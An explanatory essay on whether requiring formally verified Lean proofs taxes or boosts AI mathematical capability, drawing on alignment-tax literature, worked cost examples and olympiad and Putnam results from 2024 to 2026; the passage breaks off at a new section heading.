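# Whether requiring formally verifiable output is a capability tax or a capability boost

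## Formal proofs, natural-language proofs and the question between them

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms and results already proved. Mathematicians have nearly always written proofs in natural language, mixing prose with symbols, for other mathematicians to read and judge. A formal proof is written as computer code, in a language strict enough for a program to check every step. AI systems now produce both kinds, and people or AI graders have to assess the natural-language proofs. Some researchers think that requiring formal proofs makes an AI system less capable, while others think it makes the system better at mathematics.

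### One theorem in prose and in Lean

Take the fact that any natural number times an even number is even. In prose:

> **Theorem.** Let *m* and *n* be natural numbers. If *n* is even, then *mn* is even.
>
> **Proof.** Since *n* is even, *n* = *k* + *k* for some natural number *k*. Then *mn* = *m*(*k* + *k*) = *mk* + *mk*, which is even.

Here is the same theorem in Lean, the programming language and proof assistant in which most AI formal proofs now appear:

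```lean
import Mathlib

theorem product_even (m n : ℕ) (hn : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The statement runs from the word `theorem` to the sign `:=`. It introduces two natural numbers, gives the name `hn` to the assumption that *n* is even, and claims that *m* × *n* is even. The proof is the list of commands, called tactics, after the word `by`. Lean keeps track of a goal, which is what remains to be proved, and each tactic changes it. The `obtain` line unpacks the assumption into a number *k* and the equation *n* = *k* + *k*. The next line supplies *mk* as the number whose double should equal *mn*, so the goal becomes *mn* = *mk* + *mk*. Then `rw` rewrites *n* as *k* + *k*, `ring` does the remaining algebra, and no goal is left. If the author had typed `use k` by mistake, the goal after rewriting would have been *m*(*k* + *k*) = *k*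 + *k*, which is false for most numbers. `ring` would have failed, and Lean would have displayed an error along with the goal it could not prove.

The word `Even` and the tactic `ring` come from mathlib, Lean's shared library, which the first line imports. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) reports that mathlib held about 83,000 definitions and 161,000 theorems in late 2024. Anyone writing in Lean can use these without proving them again. Someone working in a field that mathlib does not cover has to write the definitions first.

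Tactics are a convenience for the author. When the author writes the single word `ring`, a large outer layer of Lean generates a longer chain of elementary inferences. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that chain against the basic rules of the logic. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing of the business and checks only whether the books balance. A bug in `ring` should therefore not produce a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the faulty chain. A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. The news aggregator Mereja, in *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The usual safeguard,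 which the Hindustan Times describes in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is to check a proof with several kernels written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. So "exact feedback", a verdict that is always right about whether the formal proof proves the formal statement, is an idealisation, though a fairly close one.

That verdict applies only to the formal statement. If the author had typed `Even (2 * n)` instead of `Even (m * n)`, Lean would have accepted a suitable proof, and the file would contain a true but much weaker theorem. The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is faithful, that is, whether it has the same meaning as the original prose statement.

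Faithfulness matters most in autoformalisation, where an AI system translates natural-language mathematics (statements, proofs or both) into a formal language. In *Thinking Machines*, a review of language models in mathematics, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out that even very careful prose omits much logical detail. The translator has to reconstruct the missing steps, work out what ambiguous phrases refer to, and choose among several plausible formal versions of the same idea. The formal proof is also longer than the human original. The ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, and according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026) it is probably very large in theoretical computer science.

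In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and the algebra beneath it. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,000 lines per page. Some of that length may come from bad style rather than necessity. Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, remarks in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI-generated formal proofs tend to be verbose.

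### Learning from a score

The AI systems are mostly language models, which first learn to continue text and are then often improved by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof checker can score formal proofs without human involvement, giving one if it accepts the proof and zero if it does not. Natural-language proofs need a fallible grader, either a person or a second model, that sometimes passes a wrong proof or fails a right one. In either case the score often arrives only at the end, as Asperti and colleagues note, so a long attempt with one bad step near the end may score no higher than nonsense. How much a more reliable score improves training is both a mathematical and an empirical question.

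### Why anyone would demand the formal version

Experts can take years to check a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, a panel of twelve referees was still only "99% sure" of it after four years of work. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, a project he announced in 2003 and finished in 2014. The referees had only one proof to check, and they could question Hales and Ferguson about it. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once, many of them on hard open problems.

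Referees also can't sort such a pile by how competent the writing looks, because AI's arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, and that "AI has broken that signal".

A proof checker does not need a proof to be readable. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and he published it only as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable version. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

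The certification had four parts. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was in mathlib before Alpöge's release. Dozens of people compiled his library and got the same output file. Volunteers put mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several kernels, including some by third parties, accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged that one independent kernel checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

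None of this required anyone to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, or to understand the argument. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands it. *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (Hindustan Times) points out that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. That was easy to check here because mathlib already had a short, well-known statement to compare it with. If a theorem were about objects an AI system had recently defined, people would need to read those definitions carefully.

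### The case for a boost

These are reasons to want formal proofs even if requiring them makes an AI system less capable. A more ambitious claim is that working with a checker makes the system more capable. Yang and colleagues made this case most fully in a December 2024 position paper. They argued that training on prose would become harder as the mathematics became more advanced, because worked solutions are scarce at the research frontier and a research proof has no numerical answer to compare with an answer key. A formal system addresses both problems, since it checks every attempt and each proof it accepts is a new training example. Yang and colleagues compared this to chess and Go, where fixed rules had let programs become very strong, but acknowledged that mathematics is a far larger game.

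Yang and colleagues called formal reasoning "indispensable" for reaching the next level, a claim that has held up poorly. At the time, they could write that prose-based systems had succeeded mostly on high-school mathematics, but by March 2026 Avigad was writing that AI could prove research-level theorems both formally and informally. The more modest claim that exact feedback gets more out of the same effort still holds. Yang and colleagues also described formal reasoning and prose as complementary.

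Several companies have committed to formal proof. They include Axiom Math, Harmonic, whose system is called Aristotle, and Math Inc., whose agent Gauss completed a formal proof of a celebrated result on sphere packing in eight dimensions, building on nearly two years of preparation by human volunteers. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, also lists the Chinese company ByteDance among those that have built a prover on the language. The companies' public statements are largely about trust. In Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language*, Tudor Achim, who runs Harmonic, says that Aristotle turns a user's argument into an airtight proof. Axiom wants a verified foundation on which AI agents can write software and eventually do science. These claims concern the value of the output, and all of them could be true even if requiring formal proofs made a system less capable.

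*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which formal verification could improve capability. Its system answers a problem in prose, translates the answer into Lean and tries to prove it there. When the proof fails, a second model judges whether the fault lies in the Lean code or in the mathematics. The system then either repairs the code locally or derives the mathematics again. If this works as intended, the checker certifies the final result and also exposes mistakes that the prose reasoning would have carried forward.

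### The case for a tax

The opposite view appears more in what the largest laboratories have built than in position statements. Google DeepMind's 2024 system, AlphaProof, worked in Lean. But when eleven mathematicians posted ten unpublished research problems as a challenge to AI developers in February 2026, Google DeepMind responded with Aletheia, an agent that writes natural-language proofs, and OpenAI also submitted its answers in prose. Avigad treats the episode as the informal counterpart to Math Inc.'s work in Lean. Pushmeet Kohli, who heads Google DeepMind's AI for Science work, has told Mint that progress depends on models expressing themselves in ways that mathematicians can follow. His argument is about readability, and it would be a stretch to read it as a claim that Lean reduces capability.

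One can argue that requiring Lean puts a developer at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. Language models have absorbed far more mathematical prose than Lean, so a formal requirement makes them work in their weaker language. It also makes them spend effort on details that any competent reader would grant, which leaves less for finding the idea of the proof. In some fields they must build the formal vocabulary before they can begin. Until Axiom's project, algebraic geometry was a "huge black hole" in formalised mathematics, in the words of Ashvin Swaminathan, who works there. General-purpose reasoning in prose also carries over to problems that nobody knows how to formalise, including a great many outside mathematics.

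The burden of writing formal proofs may be changing quickly. Asperti and colleagues, in a review that a journal accepted in January 2026, judged that language models were far more brittle at formal proof than at ordinary programming. By the end of that year, AI systems had written most of the Lean in two projects of more than 15 million lines each. The best systems can evidently write formal mathematics at scale, given enough computing, but how much of a burden it is for them remains an open question.

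### Putting the question to a test

The two camps also overlap more than their slogans suggest. Many current systems interleave prose and formal reasoning, as Avigad notes, and both Aristotle and Magenta start from an argument in natural language. A formal requirement means that only a formal proof accepted by the checker counts as a result, so a system may do all its reasoning in prose and still meet it. The dispute is therefore about how that requirement affects a system's performance, whatever language the system reasons in.

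One could measure this by running one AI system twice on the same problems with the same budget. In the first run, the system submits proofs in any form it likes and careful graders judge them. In the second, only formal proofs of faithful statements count. The requirement is a capability tax if the system solves fewer problems in the second run, and a capability boost if it solves more. The same comparison works for training, using two copies of a model with equal computing, one trained on the proof checker's results and the other on the judgments of fallible graders. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot settle the question because it was a single run, with no second Claude working on the same problem with the same resources but without having to finish in Lean.

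## What "tax", "boost" and "requirement" mean

The comparison between two runs of one system comes down to a subtraction:

> tax = score without the requirement − score with the requirement

If the system solves 50 problems without the requirement and 40 with it, the tax is 10. If it solves 55 with the requirement, the tax is −5, which is a boost of 5.

Both runs get the same computing budget, which has to cover everything the system uses: reasoning, translation into Lean, runs of the proof checker and, when the comparison is about training, the training too. The same requirement may be a tax on a small budget and a boost on a large one, so a figure for the tax means little without the budget. On a small budget, a system may run out of computing before it finishes its Lean code. On a large one, it can keep repairing the code and may catch mistakes that it would otherwise have submitted.

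The unrestricted run may use any form of proof, including Lean. A system that always spent its budget as well as possible could never solve more problems because of a requirement, since it could have used Lean without being told to. A requirement can therefore raise the number of problems solved only if the system, or the developer who trained it, makes poor choices without one. This is plausible, but it is a narrower claim than "Lean helps". Yang and colleagues compared training with a checker to training on prose. They could be right about that even if nobody needs a requirement, because developers who saw the gain would presumably use Lean anyway.

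### Where the word "tax" comes from

This use of "tax" comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Wiktionary's earliest quotation for *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano. He described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher.

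Yudkowsky had already made an equal-budget comparison in *Aligning adds time*, a page now on the Alignment Forum. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one careful enough to have a better than one-in-four chance of building an aligned AI and the other cutting every corner. He thought the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. One of his analogies was NASA software that was almost free of bugs and cost a hundred times as much per line. He measures the tax as a delay, whereas the subtraction above measures it as a loss of performance.

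*Alignment Tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, includes developer time, computing and lost performance in its definition of the tax. These can vary independently. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, published in March 2020, Kokotajlo distinguished performance, cost and date. He pointed out that if date alone decides a race, a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

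Two months later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Formal proof could easily pass one test and fail the other. Exact feedback might make a prover cheap to train but still leave it useless in fields that Lean's library doesn't cover. Or a developer might spend a fortune extending the library and end up with a prover as good as any.

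Ouyang and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring the tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when answering, to match the unaligned one. If it needs two attempts at every task where the other needs one, the tax is 100%. This measure suits formal proof fairly well, since a checker can pick the successful attempt out of many. It doesn't work when no amount of extra computing would let the aligned model match the unaligned one.

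Leike also shows why the same percentage tax can matter a lot or very little. In a market where customers switch easily, he thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. But if a task accounts for only 1% of a project's total cost, a 1,000% tax on it raises its cost to 11% of the original total. A company that sells an AI mathematician is closer to the first case, while one that needs a few proofs for a much larger project is closer to the second.

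Researchers found early on that the tax could be negative. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested models with and without a prompt that cast them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. On one set of evaluations, the prompt made smaller models significantly worse but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On another test, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and model size made no significant difference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found a similar pattern after training on human feedback. Small models did much worse, while the two larger ones improved on tests without worked examples and did about as well as before on tests with them.

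These results don't concern proofs, but they suggest that a Lean tax measured on one generation of models may not carry over to the next, or even to a different set of problems. They also show how a requirement can give a boost despite the catch described above. The larger models did worse without that prompt, even though anyone could have given it to them.

A Lean tax is most similar to the "legibility tax" that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a prover model to write solutions to grade-school problems that a smaller verifier model could check. People working under time pressure found the solutions easier to judge, but the prover got fewer answers right than a model trained only for correctness.

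Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it. A learned verifier has to be trained to be sound and never fully becomes so. Lean's kernel is close to sound by design, at least with respect to the formal statement. A Lean tax is therefore almost entirely a loss of completeness, meaning that the system can't put some correct mathematics into a form the checker accepts.

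### Four quantities under one name

People who argue about whether Lean makes AI "better at mathematics" may have any of four quantities in mind.

A formal-output requirement can be a tax or a boost on any of four measures. The first is the number of problems for which the system has produced a correct proof, whether or not anyone can tell that it is correct. The second is the number of problems solved and known to be solved. These two numbers are nearly equal for formal proofs of faithful statements, but for natural-language proofs the second can be much smaller until a grader checks them. The third is the cost of development, which includes training, paying graders and building libraries of definitions. The fourth is the range of questions a user can pose. A natural-language system accepts any question a person can write down, but a Lean prover needs a formal statement.

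Much of the disagreement comes from claims about different quantities. When Harmonic's Tudor Achim promises airtight proofs, he is talking about problems known to be solved. Yang and colleagues' point that every accepted proof becomes a new training example is mainly about the resources needed to develop a system. Ashvin Swaminathan's "black hole" in algebraic geometry was a gap in the range of questions covered. All three can be right, but none of them is about how many problems a system solves with and without a requirement.

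### A break-even example

In an example with invented numbers, a natural-language system and a formal one get the same 100 problems and the same budget. The natural-language system submits 95 proofs, of which 80 are right and 15 wrong. The formal system submits 60, all right. The raw tax is the difference in correct proofs, which is 20 problems.

Suppose each correct result is worth 1 and readers accept all 95 natural-language proofs. Each accepted error does damage *c*, because other people build on it. The natural-language output is then worth 80 − 15*c* and the formal output 60. They are equal when *c* = 20/15, or about 1.33. If *c* is higher, the formal requirement is a boost, as it would be if each error ruined two later results.

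Readers who fear errors will have the proofs reviewed. Suppose expert review catches every error and we deduct 0.25 of a result for each natural-language proof reviewed. The formal proofs don't need this review, but someone still has to check that each formal statement is faithful, so we deduct 0.05 of a result for each.

| | Natural-language system | Formal system |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs submitted | 95 | 60 |
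| Correct proofs | 80 | 60 |
| Cost of checking | 95 × 0.25 = 23.75 | 60 × 0.05 = 3 |
| Net value | 56.25 | 57 |

A tax of 20 has become a boost of only 0.75. If review cost 0.24 per proof, the natural-language system would be ahead again, by 57.2 to 57. Including the cost of the statement checks also raises the earlier break-even point for unreviewed proofs from 1.33 to 23/15, or about 1.53.

Assuming perfect reviewers, by contrast, favors natural language. If reviewers let through three of the 15 wrong proofs, and each does damage of 1.33, the natural-language total falls by another 4, to 52.25. Assuming that experts can finish reviewing at a quarter of a result per proof is also generous, given how long referees spent on the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

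The example is also weak because it treats all problems as equally valuable. The 20 that the formal system misses might be the hardest and most interesting of the hundred. In that case, counting problems would understate the tax, and easy checking might not make up for it.

### Four kinds of requirement

"Requiring formal proof" can mean at least four different rules:

- **Formal search:** the system must look for the proof in Lean as well as deliver it in Lean.
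- **Formal delivery:** the system may reason in any way it likes, but has to hand over a formal proof.
- **Later formalisation:** a natural-language proof counts at once, and someone has to add a formal proof afterwards.
- **Formal statement only:** the system has to state its result in Lean but may prove it in prose.

Formal search and formal delivery are formal requirements in the strict sense, because no result counts until the checker has accepted a proof. Later formalisation also ends with a checked proof, but until then people may rely on a result that turns out to be false. Under formal statement only, a fallible grader still has to judge the proof, but the claim has an exact version that anyone can later try to prove or refute in Lean.

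Any system that satisfies formal search also satisfies formal delivery, so for a system that uses its budget well, the tax from formal delivery can't be higher than the tax from formal search. It should usually be much lower, because a model can look for the idea in prose and write out the formal details once it has a proof worth writing out. Formal search makes the model work in its weaker language the whole time and spend part of its budget on routine details before it has found the idea.

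The case for a tax applies mostly to formal search, because complaints about the weaker language and the routine details matter much less if the model can think in prose first. Those who expect a boost have mostly built systems for formal delivery, such as Aristotle and Magenta. An exception is Yang and colleagues' comparison with chess and Go, which suits formal search better because a game program works within the rules at every move. Still, some of the disagreement seems to be between critics of formal search and defenders of formal delivery, who could agree with each other.

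Mathematicians themselves have mostly practised later formalisation, when they have formalised at all. Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture followed that order.

### Two hard cases

A model that reasons in prose and writes Lean only at the end still meets the rule of formal delivery, so its score belongs on the "with the requirement" side of the subtraction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it solves 80 of 100 problems in prose and formalises 90% of those proofs. It delivers 72, a tax of 8. But failed attempts at formalisation will also reveal some of its mistakes. If it can repair and formalise its proofs for more than 8 of the 20 problems it had not solved, the tax becomes a boost. Translation and problem-solving share the same computing budget, so time spent on translation leaves less for solving problems.

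Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried a similar division of labour, with a small learned verifier in place of Lean. By their account, the method of Kirchner and colleagues had reached 60% accuracy, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee instead trained one model only to solve grade-school problems, then a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, with a penalty for changing the final answer. The solver alone got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable got 22.3%.

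This is encouraging for formal delivery, but less so than it first appears. The 56.9% counts correct final answers, whether or not the verifier accepted the solutions, and a translator can copy an answer without making the argument any easier to check. Under a Lean requirement, a failed translation would score zero. The translator also used computing on top of the solver's, so the two budgets were not equal. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single model had no chance to reason before it wrote its checkable solution, which could have been another main cause of its low score. If so, a model needs room to think before it writes for the checker, and it may not need a separate translator.

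The definitions are harder to apply when a problem concerns objects that nobody has yet defined in Lean. Such a problem has no faithful Lean statement to prove, so a prover that can't write definitions scores zero however good its mathematics is. LessWrong calls the extreme case, in which a system loses all its performance, "Max Tax". How much this adds to the overall tax depends on which problems are chosen. If ten problems of this kind are added to the invented hundred and the natural-language system proves six of them, the raw tax goes from 20 in 100 to 26 in 110. A benchmark made up only of problems with existing Lean statements would still show 20 in 100, because it leaves out the problems that such a prover can't attempt.

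If the system may write the missing definitions itself, the problems that need them are no longer excluded, but people have to check the definitions because the kernel cannot. One good set of definitions can then be reused for every later problem in the field. Suppose the work that goes into the set is counted as a deduction of 3 results, and the formal system uses it to prove 4 of the ten problems. Its net score is 1, against 6 for the natural-language system. Over a hundred such problems, at the same success rates, the net scores would be 37 and 60. The tax falls from 50% of the problems to 23% with no improvement in the prover, because the deduction is made only once.

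Under formal search, formal delivery and formal statement only, a result cannot count until the definitions are available. Under later formalisation, the definitions can wait along with the formal proof. Requiring only a formal statement sounds like the mildest of the four rules, but it would exclude a natural-language proof here just as the strictest rule would.

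## Contest results in both formats, 2024 to 2026

AI developers test their models on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) every year, some with natural-language proofs and some with formal ones. The contestants are school students, who get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem asks for a proof worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The problems are new each year, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. But the contest was not designed to compare the two formats, and developers have often chosen their own time limits and graders.

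The developers themselves announced all of the scores below, although in some cases IMO graders had marked the proofs.

| System | Format | Solved | Time | Who judged the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Formal | 4 of 6 | Up to three days | Two mathematicians, by IMO rules |
| 2025: experimental model (OpenAI) | Natural language | 5 of 6 | Contest time | Three former IMO medallists |
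| 2025: Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Natural language | 5 of 6 | Contest time | IMO graders |
| 2025: Aristotle (Harmonic) | Lean | 5 of 6 | Days | Proof checker |
| 2025: ByteDance's prover | Lean | 4 of 6 | Days | Proof checker |
| 2026: Celia (Huawei) | Probably natural language | 6 of 6 | Fixed limit | IMO graders |
| 2026: dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | Natural language | 6 of 6 | Fixed limit | IMO graders |
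| 2026: Nemotron (Nvidia) | Natural language | 4 of 6 | Contest time | IMO graders |
| 2026: Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Natural language | 6 of 6 | 256,000 tokens per attempt | Three AI models, then human experts |
| 2026: AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | Lean | 6 of 6 | Unclear | Proof checker |

### Formal systems lead, then natural language

Formal systems were the first to reach a medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In 2024, AlphaProof solved three problems in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a symbolic geometry engine, solved a fourth. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions and awarded 28 points, a silver-medal score. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that this was one point short of gold.

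People had translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems started. One problem took minutes and others up to three days, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, while the students had nine hours in all. Some of the computing in those days went to further training, as AlphaProof kept learning from proofs of problem variations it had generated itself (Google DeepMind, 2024). AlphaProof also searched over proof steps in Lean, so this early success came under the strictest kind of requirement, formal search.

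In 2025 natural-language systems took the lead. OpenAI's experimental model and Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points, the lowest score that earned gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, according to Scientific American. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former medallists, rather than the IMO, marked its proofs, whereas Gemini's score was officially certified. Gemini also worked from the problems as written, without anyone translating them first. The blogger Simon Willison thought this, along with its speed, made the result much more impressive than the previous year's.

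Even official marking needs some caution. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by one of the contest's markers, describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to judge AI scripts on the spot. Coordinators normally work from confidential marking schemes and discuss marks with each other and with team leaders. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods" of the AI entrants, including how much computing they used and whether people helped.

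In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl reports that Harmonic posted formal Lean proofs of five problems and that ByteDance's Lean system solved four, which is silver-medal standard. Both systems needed the questions in a suitable form and took days to answer them.

Aristotle solved as many problems as the two natural-language systems, and all three missed Problem 6. The natural-language systems had the advantage in speed and in handling the problems as written. Running the checker let outsiders confirm Harmonic's proofs, but not how long Aristotle took or whether it had help.

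### Full marks in 2026

At the 2026 contest, held in Shanghai in July, seven of the 666 students scored 42. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social app RedNote, each said that their AI had also scored 42. According to Xiaohongshu's account in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished, had a fixed time to answer and could not intervene, and the IMO's organisers marked the solutions.

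On the formal side, Axiom Math posted AxiomProver's Lean proofs of all six problems. The company reported this result itself, but again others could check it by running Lean. Hand translation is also no longer necessary, because AxiomProver translates natural-language problems into Lean itself, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains. Someone still has to confirm that each translated statement is faithful to the original.

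Some of the other perfect scores had weaker support. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Axiom's system, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul (2026), the graders were AI agents based on Claude, which was also one of the systems tested. When Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran three of the same models with its own software and different AI graders, GPT-5.6 Sol again scored 42, but Claude Fable 5 scored 41 and Kimi K3 scored 35. Even these totals were generous, because Cline made several attempts and kept the best score on each problem.

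Anthropic was more careful with Claude Opus 5, though it was also testing its own product. The model wrote four solutions to each problem without tools, and a panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's, judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each seven points.

Nvidia's entry shows why the human check matters. The system worked entirely in natural language. Its own verifiers and a separate jury of AI models both estimated its score at about 32, but the IMO's graders gave it 30. Moshkov and colleagues traced the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of AI graders had given too much credit to proofs that earned only one point each. The median student scored zero on both problems, so the AI graders erred on hard problems, where a reliable grader would have been most useful.

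Nvidia's system won gold with four complete solutions and two points of partial credit. Google DeepMind's systems also had four complete solutions in 2024 but no partial credit, and they won silver. The gold cutoff was 29 in both years. A proof checker gives no partial credit, so comparing medals slightly favors natural language, and comparing complete solutions is fairer. Leang and colleagues used an even stricter standard when they ran their system Magenta on the 2026 problems. They counted a solution as complete only if the checker accepted the formal proof and an AI judge found that it covered Magenta's entire prose argument.

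### The Putnam exam

The Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, which has twelve problems in two three-hour sessions, offers a second comparison, with less evidence. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor gave Axiom's staff the problems as each session of the December 2025 exam began. AxiomProver had proved eight in Lean by the end of the exam and proved the other four in the following days.

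Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* counts the second problem as solved during the competition, although it took 185 minutes, five more than students had for all six problems in that session. The formal proofs were long, with the third running to 1,333 lines. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's forum, reports Axiom's claim that it verified the solutions with SafeVerify, which checks a finished Lean proof against the original formal statement. The thread also quotes Axiom's remark that a separate geometry engine is not essential. AxiomProver had handled a problem about circumcentres without one, whereas Google DeepMind had used AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry in 2024.

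Axiom uses the word "tax" for the work of formalising a proof that a person would find obvious, when discussing a problem that took 518 minutes, longer than the whole exam. This is the most direct sign of a capability tax in these contests, but the tax it shows is only in time, and there is no matching run in which AxiomProver answered in prose.

Moshkov and colleagues report that Nomos, a natural-language system, also achieved top results on this exam, using many parallel attempts and a scoring step. A different team built Nomos with a different model, so its result can't show how Axiom's system would have done in natural language.

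### Why full marks can hide a gap

By 2026 the best systems in both formats had reached the maximum olympiad score, and equal scores at that level can hide a large difference in reliability. Suppose one system solves each olympiad problem with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.90, independently of the rest. The first gets all six right with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%, and the second with probability 0.90⁶, or about 53%. Both would get full marks in about half of all contests, even though the second fails on individual problems ten times as often.

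The real gap could favor either format. The formats could also differ in cost, which the score doesn't measure. Companies choose which results to announce, so the published perfect scores may come from systems that would do worse on a second try.

The ceiling is a problem only for the strongest systems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models on the 2026 problems in several harnesses (the software that prompts a model and manages its attempts). Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both agent harnesses, while the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs. A weaker model would be a better subject for comparing the two formats, because it still has room to gain or lose from having to write Lean.

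### Format was never the only difference

Google DeepMind moved from Lean to prose between its silver in 2024 and its gold in 2025, but it also changed the model, stopped translating problems by hand and cut the time from days to hours. The two results therefore don't isolate the effect of format. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that publicly available models already had much of what they needed for comparable contest problems by March 2025. On that view, Gemini Deep Think's gold mostly realised existing potential, and the change of format may have had little to do with it.

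Scores can change substantially even when the format stays the same. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), who run the MathArena benchmark, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported similar baselines of 21.4% for Grok 4, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.1% for GPT-5, even after choosing the best of 32 candidate solutions. They then used each model in a loop that checked and revised its natural-language proofs. With each model, the loop solved five of the six problems.

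The *AutoFyn Technical Report* gives a similar result for 2026. The same model, GLM 5.2, scored 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. That 11.3-point difference is larger than the one problem by which ByteDance's Lean prover trailed the leaders in 2025, so a better harness might have closed that gap without changing the format.

The entries also used different amounts of compute, and outsiders often can't tell how large the differences were. Nvidia is an exception, since Moshkov and colleagues put its whole competition run at about 4,800 GPU-hours. A fair comparison would need the compute used by each Lean entry, including any training during the contest.

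AlphaProof searched for its proofs in Lean, while Aristotle, a later formal entry, reasons in prose first. So some of the improvement in Lean scores since 2024 probably comes from better reasoning in prose.

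## Research-level and graduate problems: how large the formal gap is and what causes it

Olympiad problems need only school mathematics, but a graduate problem may involve Galois groups or Banach spaces. Using these in Lean requires knowing how mathlib defines them and what it calls the theorems about them. Three groups of researchers have each posed a set of advanced problems in both prose and Lean, and all three found gaps far larger than any on contest problems. But newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, and by October 2026 the best systems could prove nearly all the problems in one graduate-level Lean test.

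### The same problems in prose and in Lean

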